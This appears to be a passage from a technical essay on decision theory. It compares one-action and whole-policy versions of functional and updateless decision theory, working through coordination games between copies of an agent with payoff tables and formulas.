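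Breaking the tie between the two winning outcomes isn't enough either. Suppose the copies get \$12 each when copy 1 chooses A and copy 2 chooses B, but still \$10 each when they do the reverse. If they assume opposite outputs, copy 1 compares \$12 for A with \$10 for B and takes A. Copy 2 compares \$10 for A with \$12 for B and takes B. They get \$12 each, and their assumption turns out to be true. But if they assume matching outputs, they still expect \$0 from each option. The extra \$2 makes it useful to assume opposite outputs, but it doesn't give the copies any reason to believe that assumption. An agent that acts only on what it can prove would have the same difficulty as before, because "everyone who sees the number 1 chooses A" doesn't imply any particular payoff until the choice for 2 is also settled.

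### Tossing coins

Copies that can't predict each other might randomise. If each tosses its own fair coin, they choose different options half the time, so each expects \$5. This is the best they can do with independent coins and the same odds. When each chooses A with probability $p$, the chance that they differ is $2p(1-p)$, and each expects $20p(1-p)$ dollars, which peaks at \$5 when $p$ is one half.

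That is better than a certain \$0, but it's only half of what is available. To do better, the copies have to use different odds for different numbers. If copy 1 chooses A with probability $p_1$ and copy 2 with probability $p_2$, each expects

$$10\,[\,p_1(1-p_2) + p_2(1-p_1)\,]$$

dollars. This reaches \$10 only when one probability is 1 and the other is 0, so the coins no longer do anything. The copies would again be following a plan that assigns an option to each number.

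Even the \$5 requires physically independent coins. Many programs use pseudo-random digits, which a fixed calculation generates from a starting value called the seed. Copies with the same generator and seed would get the same digit and choose the same option.

A better arrangement of the coins might close the gap. *Cached correlated randomization* suggests one for a different game, which it credits to Wichardt (2008). Two copies of Alice each choose one of two coffee shops. They gain 5 if they meet, but lose 1 if their enemy Bob is there too. With independent fair coins they meet only half the time, and their expected payoff is 2.25 after allowing for Bob. If both could follow the same coin, they would always meet and their expected payoff would be 4.5. Copies can't toss a common coin once they are apart, so the paper proposes that Alice generate a long list of random numbers beforehand and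 memorize it for her future copies to use.

The list helps the copies make the same choice, but the number game requires them to choose different options. Both copies would read the same digit from the list, so they would choose the same option if they acted on that digit alone. One of them has to reverse the digit, and they can only use their numbers to work out which one. If they already have a rule for doing that, they can use it to choose different options without the list.

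### Whether the right mathematical intuition would be enough

Dai's two cases leave open the possibility that copy 2 would choose B whether copy 1 chose A or B. He assumes that if $S(1)=A$ implies a certain option for copy 2, then $S(1)=B$ implies the other option or the same one according to a symmetrical pattern. But being number 1 and being number 2 are different inputs, so a defender of UDT1 can reject the symmetry.

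McAllister's formal statement of UDT1 makes it possible to check this reply. The agent has a set of inputs it might receive and a set of outputs it might return. It also has a list of programs that describe the parts of the world it cares about, and the possible execution histories of those programs, which record everything that might happen when they run. A utility function $U$ assigns a value to each combined history $e$. Finally, the agent has a *mathematical intuition* $M$. For any input $x$, output $y$ and history $e$, $M(x,y,e)$ is the probability that $e$ would be the actual history if the agent returned $y$ on receiving $x$. For each pair $x$ and $y$, these probabilities add up to 1. On receiving $x$, the agent computes

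$$EU_x(y) = \sum_e M(x,y,e)\,U(e)$$

for each possible $y$ and returns the output with the highest score.

Like FDT's one-action rule, this formula compares outputs for one input at a time. FDT gets the relevant probabilities from its prior and its graph, while UDT1 takes $M$ as given. McAllister notes that Dai doesn't explain exactly how $M$ works, and that the formalism leaves open how much access $M$ has to the source code of the world's programs.

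The number game has one world program, which runs the agent once on "1" and once on "2". There are four histories. In AB, for instance, copy 1 returns A and copy 2 returns B. Adding up both copies' winnings, AB and BA are worth 20, and AA and BB are worth 0. A sensible $M$ must give zero probability to any history that contradicts the output under consideration, so if copy 1 is considering B, the history can't be AA or AB. Within that limit, the defender can choose the following predictions, each with probability 1:

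| Copy | Output it considers | History that $M$ predicts | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | AB | 20 |
| 1 | B | BB | 0 |
| 2 | A | AA | 0 |
| 2 | B | AB | 20 |

Copy 1 returns A, copy 2 returns B, and each gets \$10. Neither calculation has a tie, and the agent follows UDT1 exactly. So a UDT1 agent can win the number game.

The argument supports the linking repair less than it may seem to. In this table, copy 2 chooses B whatever copy 1 does, and copy 1 chooses A whatever copy 2 does. The successful agent treats the two outputs as independent and already has the right expectation about each, so it doesn't infer the other copy's choice from its own. An FDT agent with two unlinked variables could win in the same way if its prior made it certain that FDT returns A on "1" and B on "2".

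A critic could naturally object that the defender cheated by writing the answer into $M$, since an equally permissible $M$ makes the copies lose. In this second $M$, the first two rows are the same, but copy 2 expects copy 1 to choose B. Copy 2 then predicts BA if it chooses A and BB if it chooses B, so it chooses A. Copy 1 also chooses A, and they get nothing. If a builder can fill in $M$ separately for each problem, some UDT1 agent will make the best choice in it and another will make the worst, so the existence of the first agent is only weak evidence of the theory's quality.

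The defender's more interesting reply is to impose standards on $M$ that don't refer to who wins. The predictions should be certain, since the game has no chance events, and accurate about the utility the agent actually gets. They should also remain accurate under intervention. If someone changed one run's output without touching the other run, the resulting history should be the one $M$ predicted for the changed output.

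These standards rule out all but two of the sixteen possible versions of $M$ with certain predictions. There are sixteen because each of the four rows in the table has two permissible predictions. The intervention standard requires each copy to hold the other's actual output fixed in both of its own rows, which leaves one candidate for each actual history. The candidate for AA fails because copy 1 would predict 0 from A and 20 from B, so it would choose B. The candidate for BB fails in the same way. One of the remaining versions produces AB and the other produces BA, and in both of them each copy gets \$10.

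The same standards don't work in other games. They select the game's Nash equilibria in unrandomised choices, which are the outcomes in which no player would do better by changing its own choice alone. The number game has two such equilibria, and both are best possible outcomes, but the guard–inmate dilemma with the harsher payoffs has a bad one. If $M$ predicts that each copy will defect whatever the other does, both copies defect, as in the earlier calculation. The predictions are certain, accurate, and correct about what would happen if only one copy changed its choice. This $M$ therefore meets all three standards, but the copies still miss out on an average payoff of 3.5 each.

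Even the number game has a further problem, because two versions of $M$ remain. If copy 1 used the version that produces AB and copy 2 used the one that produces BA, both would choose A and get nothing. They avoid this because they are runs of one program with one $M$, which the builder fixed before Omega handed out any numbers. The builder might have picked the first version by a trivial rule such as alphabetical order. But by picking a version, the builder settled what both copies would do, which comparing single outputs was supposed to determine.

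Even a better-understood $M$ might need a builder to choose for it. In UDT, $M$ is meant to be a general algorithm that examines whatever world programs it receives and estimates what would follow from an output. To be certain that copy 2 returns B, $M$ would have to derive this from the description of the game and the agent's program. But the agent's program contains $M$, so what copy 2 returns depends partly on what $M$ concludes. It's hard to see how the description of the number game could favour AB over BA, so a sensible $M$ might be uncertain about what copy 2 returns.

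The copies can still coordinate when the agent is uncertain what they will choose, as long as it considers a different choice slightly more likely for each. If the agent gives a 51% chance to copy 1 choosing A and a 51% chance to copy 2 choosing B, then copy 1 values A at 10.2 and B at 9.8. It chooses A, and by the same calculation copy 2 chooses B. But if the agent thinks that each copy has a 51% chance of choosing A regardless of its number, both copies will choose B to avoid matching the other, and both will get nothing. The existence argument shows that UDT1 can use a helpful asymmetry between the inputs if it has one, but not that it can find one. Until somebody specifies $M$ more fully, it's unclear whether it could.

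### An easy game

Another response to Dai is that no decision theory should need repair to solve a game as easy as the number game. A person who receives number 1 may think of the familiar pairing of 1 with A and 2 with B. She notices that the pairing came to her spontaneously, infers that it probably came to her copy too, and chooses A. Her copy, who receives 2, reasons similarly and chooses B.

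This works even if Omega replaces A and B with two made-up words and lists them in a different order for each copy. As long as both copies receive the same words, they can sort them alphabetically and let copy 1 take the first and copy 2 the second. The copies use the same sorting rule because they run the same program. The method is less dependable for players without a common program. If the labels were spades and clubs, one player might put clubs first because of the alphabet, and another might put spades first because they are the highest suit in bridge.

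Dai answers that he did not intend the game to be difficult and had given a way to solve it himself. He wanted to know whether an agent could find the right choice by considering only logical correlation, meaning what its output on one input implies about its output on another. He also distinguishes between choosing well in a particular problem and designing an algorithm that will choose well in that problem and every other one it might face. Someone who notices that 1 goes with A has chosen well in this game, but designing the algorithm also requires explaining what in it makes it look for such a pairing, and why it should look for one here but not in the prisoner's dilemma with copies.

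Dai's critics could say that an expected-utility maximiser only needs good habits for breaking ties, and that an agent without them would acquire them if it expected to play games like this. That's probably true, but the agent would have to choose the habits for their effect on both copies together. A habit of taking the same option whatever its number is useless. The useful habit is "A on 1, B on 2" or its reverse, so the agent has to compare whole assignments of options to numbers before it uses its own number to pick its option. UDT1.1 makes that comparison explicitly.

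## Choosing a whole policy instead of one action

An agent in any asymmetric dilemma can run UDT1.1 as a procedure:

1. Set the observation aside.
2. List every possible policy.
3. Work out the expected value of each policy, supposing that every copy follows it.
4. Choose the policy with the highest value, using a fixed rule to break ties.
5. Look up the actual observation in that policy and perform the action it assigns.

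The agent uses its observation only in the last step, when it looks up the action its policy assigns to that observation. Two copies in different roles therefore do the same calculation on the same inputs before that step and arrive at the same policy. They may then act differently, because the policy can assign different actions to different observations.

### The formula and the policy node

McAllister builds UDT1.1 from the same parts as UDT1, with one change. The mathematical intuition $M$ now takes a whole input-output mapping $f$ instead of one input and one output, and $M(f,e)$ is the probability that $e$ would be the actual history if the agent implemented $f$. The agent computes

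$$EU(f) = \sum_e M(f,e)\,U(e), \qquad f^* = \operatorname{argmax}_f\ EU(f),$$

and on receiving $x$ it returns $f^*(x)$. The sum doesn't mention $x$, so the agent can do it once, before it has observed anything, and remember the result.

This change removes most of the trouble with $M$ in the number game, because a mapping settles both outputs. If the agent implements "A on 1, B on 2", the history can only be AB, so there is just one permissible $M$ and nowhere for the builder to write in the answer. ($M$ still has work to do when the world contains something besides the agent, such as a coin toss or an unreliable predictor.)

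Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT that chooses policies, but they don't print a formula for it. In the comments on *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games*, its author suggests how one might go: add a policy node upstream of every individual FDT decision, let its values be all the combinations of those decisions, and intervene on that node. In FDT's notation this becomes

$$\pi^* = \operatorname{argmax}_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big(V \mid do(\mathrm{POL}(\underline{P},\underline{G})=\pi)\big), \qquad \text{perform } \pi^*(x).$$

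$\mathrm{POL}(\underline{P},\underline{G})$ is the policy node. In the guard–inmate dilemma, it has arrows to $\mathrm{FDT}(\underline{P},\underline{G},\underline{g})$ and $\mathrm{FDT}(\underline{P},\underline{G},\underline{i})$, each of which takes the value that the policy assigns to its observation. As before, arrows run from these nodes to the two acts and the outcome.

The policy node resembles the shared computation $C$ that a defender of FDT might have put at the top of the graph, but the agent now intervenes on the node itself instead of below it, so the change affects both recommendations. The node can also make the copies act differently, which a single variable shared by both roles could not do. In a game with two options, the policy node has four values instead of the shared variable's two.

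The repair makes the asymmetric game resemble the ordinary twin dilemma, where the variable on which the copies intervened also had no $x$ in its name. Both copies run the same function on the same input, but the function now returns a policy instead of an action.

A published definition of FDT already works in nearly this way. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) give each decision $D$ a second variable $\tilde{D}$ for the decision rule, which fixes how the agent responds to whatever it observes. Their FDT agent maximises $\mathbb{E}[U \mid do(\tilde{D}=\tilde{d})]$. They acknowledge in a footnote that FDT as originally presented selects only the action for the current observation, but treat it as selecting the whole rule for simplicity. This simplification doesn't change the verdicts in their examples, which are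 Newcomb's problem, its transparent version and the symmetric twin dilemma, but it makes a large difference when copies are in different roles.

They also explain why choosing a policy would not be enough without FDT's view of what the choice affects. If an intervention on the decision rule is read as physically rewiring a single copy, the twin's wiring stays as it was. A copy that compares policies on this reading will defect in the twin dilemma, since defecting does better against any fixed opponent. The intervention must instead represent a change in what the program returns wherever it runs.

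There is a simple argument for comparing policies instead of single actions. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) points out that an agent choosing policies can always imitate one that conditions on its observations, while the reverse isn't true. A similar argument applies to the one-action rule. Any two actions it chooses separately form a policy, so an agent comparing policies will consider that pair too. If the agent values the policies correctly, it will do at least as well as the one-action rule, judged from before the observation.

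### The number game

In the number game, where the copies win \$10 each by choosing different options, there are four policies:

| Policy | Copy 1 does | Copy 2 does | Each gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A on 1, A on 2 | A | A | \$0 |
| A on 1, B on 2 | A | B | \$10 |
| B on 1, A on 2 | B | A | \$10 |
| B on 1, B on 2 | B | B | \$0 |

Each row specifies what both copies do, so neither has to predict the other. The two middle rows tie for best, so the agent needs a rule for choosing between them. Suppose it picks the one that comes first alphabetically. Both copies then select "A on 1, B on 2", so Copy 1 chooses A and Copy 2 chooses B.

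Both copies have to break the tie the same way. If copy 1 picked the policy in the second row and copy 2 picked the one in the third, both would choose A and get nothing, even though no policy does better than either of these. If they picked the opposite rows, both would choose B and also get nothing.

A tie-breaking rule can easily go wrong here. Unlike alphabetical order, the rule "Among the best policies, take the one that gives A to me" would lead copy 1 to select the second row and copy 2 the third. The word "me" makes the choice in step 4 depend on the observation, which the agent was supposed to have set aside. A private coin toss does a little better. The copies select the same row half the time, so each expects \$5, the same as they could get by tossing coins over A and B directly.

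So the tie-breaking rule can be arbitrary, but it must be the same in every copy and must not depend on the copy's position. Copies of one program automatically share a rule, though other players may not. In the online post *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium*, Vladimir Slepnev suggests that even players who aren't copies could reason this way if they all have the same utility function. Each would follow the simplest Nash equilibrium that gives everyone the highest possible expected utility. A commenter objects that this isn't necessarily a player's best choice if the others have settled on something else, and Slepnev agrees that his claim was too strong. In the number game, for example, a player who thinks "A on 1, B on 2" is simplest gets nothing with a partner who thinks the reverse is simplest.

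The tie-breaking rule is needed only when policies tie. In the version that pays \$12 for "A on 1, B on 2", both copies select that policy without it, whereas the one-action rule remained stuck. The repair therefore adds more than a good way of breaking ties.

### The guard–inmate dilemma

In the guard–inmate dilemma, a policy's value is the average of what the guard and the inmate get under it. Averaging is natural here because either copy could have had either role, though it needs more justification when the players' interests differ in other ways. The table gives these averages for three sets of payoffs. The original and harsher sets come from the earlier calculations. The milder set comes from the first prisoner's dilemma between twins, with 1 added to each of the guard's payoffs.

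| Policy | Original payoffs | Harsher payoffs | Milder payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate in both roles | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Cooperate as guard, defect as inmate | 0.5 | −1 | 2 |
| Defect as guard, cooperate as inmate | 0.5 | −1 | 2 |
| Defect in both roles | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 |

"Cooperate in both roles" is strictly the best policy in every column. A guard and an inmate who run the procedure both select it, look up their own role and cooperate.

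Choosing a whole policy improves on the published formula under the harsher payoffs. Each row specifies what the inmate does, so the guard's choice no longer depends on how likely it thinks the inmate is to cooperate.

The copies don't need to be in symmetrical positions either. Doubling the guard's payoffs defeated the argument for a shared variable, but it hardly affects the policy calculation. Cooperating in both roles is worth 5.5, defecting only as guard 3.5, defecting in both roles −0.5, and defecting only as inmate −1.5.

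It matters that the agent actually sets its observation aside. Suppose the guard lists all four policies but values them by its own payoffs alone. With the original payoffs, cooperating in both roles is worth 4, while "defect as guard, cooperate as inmate" is worth 6, so the guard picks the second policy and defects. The inmate, using its own payoffs, prefers "cooperate as guard, defect as inmate", worth 5 against 3, and defects too. Each copy picks a policy under which the other cooperates, but neither follows the other's policy, so they end up with 0 and −1, as they did under the one-action rule with roles taken as given.

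This supports a warning from MacDermott and colleagues that selecting a policy while still conditioning on observations "will not have the desired effect". To act as it would have committed itself to act, an agent has to choose a policy instead of an action and also stop conditioning on observations. They add that it is somewhat difficult to construct a reasonable problem in which choosing a policy would change what a conditioning agent does. That is plausible for the single decisions they study, but the number game, which involves two copies, seems to be such a problem. Both positions in the game have the same payoffs, so a copy that conditions on its number still values the four policies at 0, 10, 10 and 0, and wins by choosing among them.

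The games therefore call for different parts of the repair:

| | One action, role taken as given | One action, updateless | Whole policy, role taken as given | Whole policy, updateless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Number game** | may lose | may lose | win | win |
| **Guard–inmate, original payoffs** | defect | cooperate | defect | cooperate |
| **Guard–inmate, harsher payoffs** | defect | depends on expectations | defect | cooperate |

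The policy version, shown in the last column, also passes the self-endorsement test from *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games*. An agent who already uses it gains nothing by installing a cooperative rule before the cloning, because her copies will cooperate anyway.

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, sketch a general proof that a UDT1.1 agent, which compares all policies, never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. They assume that a policy's value depends only on the outward behaviour it produces. For any policy that involves the agent rewriting itself, another policy produces the same behaviour without the rewriting, so it is just as good. The proof relies on a single maximisation covering everything the agent will ever do, which they consider unrealistic.

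### The instruction game

Slepnev offers another test in the discussion under his post. Two players sit in separate rooms, each with buttons numbered 1 and 2. The experimenter tells each player which button to press, and the two instructions may be the same or different. Both players win \$500 if both obey, \$100 if only one obeys, and nothing if neither obeys.

Suppose that the players are copies of one program, and that the experimenter picks each instruction with an independent fair coin. There are four policies:

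| Policy | Told 1 | Told 2 | Each expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey | press 1 | press 2 | \$500 |
| Always press 1 | press 1 | press 1 | \$175 |
| Always press 2 | press 2 | press 2 | \$175 |
| Disobey | press 2 | press 1 | \$0 |

Under "always press 1", a player obeys only when the instruction is 1. Both players obey with probability one quarter, exactly one obeys with probability one half, and neither obeys with probability one quarter, so the expected payoff is $\tfrac14(500)+\tfrac12(100)=175$. The policy version selects "obey" without a tie.

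The players should obviously obey. The game is interesting because the right policy assigns different buttons to different observations. An agent that assumed its copy would press the same button as itself, whatever the instructions, would compare only the two middle rows. Since these are equal, it would settle on one of them and expect \$175. That expectation would be correct, because its copies would then behave as assumed. If the agent instead assumed that its copy would obey exactly when it did, it would compare \$500 with \$0 and obey. As in the number game, the result of linking the choices depends on whether the modeller calls the options "1" and "2" or "obey" and "disobey".

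The one-action rule with *separate* variables does better than one might expect. Take an updateless copy that has been told to press 1, and let $w$ be the probability that the program obeys when told to press 2. If the copy sets its output for "1" to "obey", the four pairs of instructions contribute as follows. When both players hear 1, both obey and get \$500. When they hear different numbers, which happens in two of the four cases, they get $100+400w$. When both hear 2, they get $500w$. Averaging gives

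$$\text{obey on 1: } \tfrac14\big(500 + 2(100+400w) + 500w\big) = 175 + 325w,$$

$$\text{disobey on 1: } \tfrac14\big(0 + 2(100w) + 500w\big) = 175w.$$

Obeying is better by $175+150w$, whatever $w$ is. The same is true for the other instruction, so the copies obey and win \$500 without comparing policies. Slepnev nevertheless presents this as a game that UDT1 can't solve and UDT1.1 can. Whether he is right depends on how the agent reasons.

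### What the repair adds

The instruction game is part of an argument between Slepnev and Abram Demski about what UDT1.1 does that UDT1 doesn't. Demski describes choosing a global policy as selecting an equilibrium. When all the players want the same thing, the best policy is always a Nash equilibrium, but worse policies can be equilibria too. He thinks UDT1 may end up at one of the worse equilibria, while UDT1.1 chooses the best one directly.

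Slepnev replies that UDT1.1 addresses a different problem from equilibrium selection, and he uses two games to show this. In the first, Alice and Bob each have two buttons and no instructions. They win \$100 each if both press 1, \$200 each if both press 2, and nothing otherwise. UDT1 solves this game even though it has two equilibria to select from. The instruction game has only one equilibrium, but UDT1 can't find it. He concludes that UDT1.1 makes more equilibria reachable.

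Slepnev's agent reasons by proof. When it receives an observation, a UDT1 agent looks for theorems of the form "if all my instances that receive this observation take this action, I get this much". In the game without instructions, Alice and Bob receive the same input, so "if all my instances press 2, I get \$200" is easy to prove. In the instruction game, suppose that one player is told to press 1 and the other is told to press 2. The first player looks for a theorem that starts "if everyone told to press 1 obeys", but the winnings also depend on what their shared program does when told to press 2. The agent therefore finds no theorem that gives a definite amount and has nothing to compare. A UDT1.1 agent looks for theorems about whole mappings from observations to actions, and "if all my instances obey every instruction, I get \$500" is as easy to prove as the theorem in the first game.

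Slepnev could have chosen a better example. An agent that also proved upper and lower limits would see that obeying guarantees at least \$100 and that disobeying never pays more than \$100. It would obey without any theorem about the exact amount. The number game with the \$12 prize, which he also mentions, avoids this weakness because either option might pay nothing. A copy can't use the limits to choose between them, so the agent needs to reason about the whole mapping.

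Demski's agent always assigns probabilities to what its other instances will do, so it can always put a value on each action. In response to Slepnev's instruction game, Demski says that obeying is better unless the agent thinks its own obedience makes its copy less likely to obey. The calculation above supports this, and even in that exception disobeying can at most tie, since obeying never pays less than \$100. UDT1's difficulty for this kind of agent is therefore something other than the instruction game.

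*Understanding Trust* illustrates the difficulty with a game in which one agent chooses twice. The agent presses a red or a green button. The experimenter then erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second time, and asks again. It gets \$10 if it presses green both times, \$5 if it presses red both times, and otherwise nothing. Let $\rho$ be the probability that the other instance presses red. Pressing red is worth $5\rho$ and pressing green is worth $10(1-\rho)$, so UDT1 presses red whenever $\rho$ is above two thirds. If it has that expectation at both points, it presses red twice, so its expectation is correct, but it gets \$5 instead of \$10. UDT1.1 compares the four policies, worth \$10, \$5, \$0 and \$0, and presses green both times. Demski and colleagues note that UDT1 would also press green every time if it couldn't tell the two occasions apart.

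That last remark casts some doubt on Slepnev's game without instructions. Alice and Bob are in separate rooms, and if each knows who they are, their inputs differ. Alice would then press 1 if she thought Bob was more than two thirds likely to do so, and could end up with \$100 instead of \$200. Demski makes the related point in the discussion that a UDT1 agent can solve the game if it believes the players' choices are correlated, but nothing in UDT1 ensures that it will.

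The published FDT formula works with probabilities and gives every action a value, so Demski's description fits it better than Slepnev's does. In the guard–inmate dilemma with the harsher payoffs, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable once each copy counts both roles, and the policy version selects the better one. The policy version can also give agents that reason by probability an equilibrium they would not otherwise have reached, much as Slepnev says. In the number game, if both copies think the other is slightly more likely to choose A, both will choose B, which isn't an equilibrium, whereas the policy "A on 1, B on 2" is. Demski raises this possibility when he asks whether UDT1.1 is there to ensure that the players are in any equilibrium at all. Slepnev accepts that the difference between the theories may become fuzzier once the agent uses a mathematical intuition instead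 of proofs, and says that the only way to know is to formalise that intuition.

He also finds it mystifying that FDT, which came out after UDT1.1, went back to handling observations as UDT1 does. The footnote where Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer policies suggests that they hadn't abandoned the idea and had only left it out of the formula.

The policy version settles which equilibrium copies of one program reach, because every copy uses the same list and tie-breaking rule. Separate UDT agents don't have that advantage. In a later post, *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, Demski asks how two such agents are supposed to predict and trust each other. He notes that in most accounts of how players reach an equilibrium, they learn it by playing the game repeatedly, in reality or in their imaginations.

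## Deciding whether the policy version is still functional decision theory

The policy version handles asymmetric dilemmas better than the published formula, but it might be a different theory. The main evidence that Yudkowsky and Soares regard it as their own theory is a pair of footnotes.

### The footnotes and the exchange about them

Yudkowsky and Soares mention their preference for policies in the first footnote, alongside their definitions of the three theories. In the second, which comes much later, in their discussion of the blackmailer's program, they explain that the preferred version intervenes on a node written FDT(−) to choose a policy, which the agent then applies to her inputs. They write that the difference "only matters in multi-agent dilemmas so far as we can tell".

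So the repair is not an ad hoc response to the guard–inmate dilemma, but the footnotes are too brief to define it. Read literally, the dash in FDT(−) replaces all of FDT's inputs, so setting that node would also determine what FDT recommends to agents with other beliefs and goals. That would conflict with the smoking lesion graph, which treats FDT run with a different utility function as a separate variable. The first footnote describes policies as mappings from observations to actions, which favours leaving only the observation blank, as the node $\mathrm{POL}(\underline{P},\underline{G})$ does.

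*FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* concluded that a self-modifying AI should probably use UDT or something like it, not FDT. Menotim quoted the first footnote and replied that the simpler versions of both theories have the defect and that the same change repairs both. Menotim's comment led to the note limiting the post's criticism. The post's author agreed that a policy node "seems to work" and admitted to not having read the paper carefully enough, but still complained that such a "critical distinction" should have been in the formula.

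Slepnev's harsher complaint under *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium*, that FDT went back to UDT1, is right about the printed formula but wrong about what Yudkowsky and Soares preferred. The guard–inmate post makes a good case that the distinction between choosing actions and choosing policies belonged in the main text. Several of the paper's general claims depend on it, including the claim that FDT agents always act as they would have precommitted to act. The paper's voting example may also depend on it. Ten agents can each spend \$1,000 to vote, and each receives \$1,000,000 if all ten do. Yudkowsky and Soares say FDT agents will vote because they know the others reason symmetrically.

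Suppose each voter sees her own name on a polling card. The published formula then has ten separate variables, one for each name. Let $v$ be the probability that the other nine all vote. For a voter who takes her name as given, voting is worth $1{,}000{,}000v - 1{,}000$ dollars and staying home is worth nothing, so she votes only if $v$ is above 0.001. If she is updateless and could have had any of the ten names, the threshold falls only to 0.0001, so ten agents who expect each other to stay home will still do so, and their expectations will be correct. The policy "vote, whatever the name on the card" is worth \$999,000 to each of them. Unless something else links the ten variables, the paper's verdict depends on the version in the footnotes.

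"Multi-agent" is also a misleading label for the cases where policies matter, because some of them involve only one agent. Suppose one person wakes up in a red or a blue room and chooses A or B. A predictor works out what she would have chosen in a room of the other colour, and she wins \$100 if the two choices differ. Her four policies have the same structure as those in the number game.

The difficulty can also arise without a tie. Suppose that a program reads a binary digit and then decides whether to press a button. A predictor who doesn't know the digit works out what the program would do in each case. The program gets 1 if it would press on both digits, 0 if it would press on neither, −99 if only on 0 and −100 if only on 1. If it expects not to press on one digit, it won't press on the other, so it can end up with 0 even though pressing on both would get it 1. The footnotes are correct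 only if "multi-agent" includes a single agent whose choices in different possible situations have to be coordinated.

### What the change does to FDT's commitments

When only one observation is possible, choosing a policy is the same as choosing an action, so the two formulas are equivalent. The policy version therefore makes the same recommendations as FDT in Newcomb's problem, the symmetric twin dilemma and the smoking lesion problem.

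The policy version also keeps the verdict in a two-observation case that Yudkowsky and Soares use against EDT. An agent hears a rumour of termites that would cost her \$1,000,000. An honest predictor sends her a letter if exactly one of two things is true: the rumour is false and she will pay \$1,000 on receiving the letter, or the rumour is true and she won't pay. Let $p$ be the probability of termites. A policy of refusing costs her $1{,}000{,}000p$ dollars on average, and a policy of paying costs $1{,}000(1-p)$ dollars more. She refuses under either formula, because she has nothing to decide when no letter comes.

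The policy version treats FDT's main commitments as follows:

| Commitment | Published formula | Policy version | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the output of a procedure | One action, for the actual observation | One action for every observation | Extended |
| Respect subjunctive dependence | Follow what depends on that one output | Follow what depends on any of the outputs | Kept, with added links between outputs |
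| Intervene on a graph | Set $\mathrm{FDT}(\underline{P},\underline{G},\underline{x})$ | Set $\mathrm{POL}(\underline{P},\underline{G})$ | Kept, but moved upstream |
| Maximise expected utility | Compare actions | Compare policies | Kept |
| Use the observation without conditioning on it | It selects the variable to set | It selects an action from the chosen policy | Changed |

Yudkowsky and Soares introduce FDT with the question "Which output of this very function would yield the best outcome?" If the function has several possible inputs, the question could be about its output for one of them or for all of them. The policy version uses the second reading. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill complains that he can't tell whether FDT assesses acts, decision procedures or something else. He compares this with rule-consequentialism, which can judge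 rules by their consequences and acts by whether they follow the best rules. The policy version helps with this complaint because it has the same structure. It ranks policies by their expected value, and an act is right if the best policy assigns it to the agent's observation.

Yudkowsky and Soares reject a similar idea, but their reason doesn't count against the policy version. They consider a variant in which the agent asks which *other* decision function would be best to use, and then imitates that function. The variant was meant to avoid supposing that a fixed function returns something it doesn't return. They reject it because it still requires this kind of supposition. A predictor in Newcomb's problem examines the agent's actual procedure, so the agent would have to imagine the predictor responding as if that procedure behaved like the other function. The policy version accepts such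 suppositions from the start.

The policy version also makes the link between the guard and the inmate easier to defend. Under the one-action rule, a modeller had to argue that two separate recommendations depended on each other. A program that follows the policy procedure computes one policy and then looks up its role, so the arrows from the policy node match how it runs. They would be wrong for an agent that learns its role before it starts to think.

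Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, asks whether an agent who supposes that FDT gives a different output for one problem may hold FDT's outputs for other problems fixed. Choosing a policy settles this for every observation the policy covers, because it sets all of those outputs together, but the question remains for problems the policy leaves out. Schwarz also finds it odd that FDT can evaluate an act only by scenarios where the agent doesn't perform it. Refusing blackmail, for instance, scores well because the blackmail never happens. This oddity largely disappears when the agent evaluates policies, since someone who is never blackmailed can still have a policy of refusing.

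The largest change, shown in the last row of the table, is that the agent always intervenes on the same node instead of changing the node in response to an observation. The policy version still lets the agent use an observation without discarding the possibilities that the observation rules out, which was the purpose of the old arrangement.

It therefore seems fair to call the policy version functional decision theory, although the printed formula doesn't define that version. It is harder to say how the policy version differs from UDT1.1. The two would choose the same policies if UDT1.1's mathematical intuition $M$ supplied the same probabilities as FDT's prior and graph, and if both used the same tie-breaking rule.

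### FDT as a search over programs

FDT can also be restated without any graph. The modeller writes the world as a program that takes a policy as its input and returns a utility, and the agent looks for the best input:

$$\text{policy}^* = \operatorname{argmax}_{\text{policy}}\ \text{world}(\text{policy}).$$

In Newcomb's problem the world program calls the policy twice, once when the predictor simulates the agent and once when the agent chooses. Subjunctive dependence is just this use of the same function in two places. If the agent considers a different policy, both calls return a different answer. A CDT agent in effect imagines overwriting the result of the second call while the program is running, which leaves the prediction unchanged.

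The guard–inmate dilemma needs one addition, which is to pass each copy's role to the policy:

```
def world(policy):
    guard_act = policy("guard")
    inmate_act = policy("inmate")
    return (guard_payoff(guard_act, inmate_act)
            + inmate_payoff(guard_act, inmate_act)) / 2
```

The four policies get the same values as before, so the search picks cooperation in both roles. To reproduce the one-action rule, the agent would have to change the policy's output for "guard" while keeping its output for "inmate" fixed. Nothing in the program is a reason to change only one output. The restatement makes choosing a policy look natural and choosing one action look like an arbitrary restriction.

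This only modestly supports the claim that FDT was about policies all along. The search is defined over policies, whereas the published formula ranges over actions. Anyone who replaces actions with policies has made the repair, even if the new notation makes the change easy to miss.

The restatement also leaves the modeller to decide which parts of the world call the agent's policy. If the second line of the program called a separate function, `other_policy("inmate")`, the guard's search would no longer affect the inmate. This is the same decision as whether to draw an arrow in the graph. It is easy for exact copies, but the restatement makes it no easier for agents who are merely similar.

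### What the agent has to set aside

The policy procedure begins by setting the observation aside, so the agent has to know what counts as an observation. In Dai's version of the number game, Omega tells each copy its number before explaining the rules, so copy 1 already knows its number when it learns that it needs to coordinate. One might think that it can then choose only what to do on "1", and no longer a whole mapping.

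A program can avoid this by storing the number, choosing a mapping without consulting it, and then looking up the number in the mapping. This requires no earlier promise or outside enforcement.

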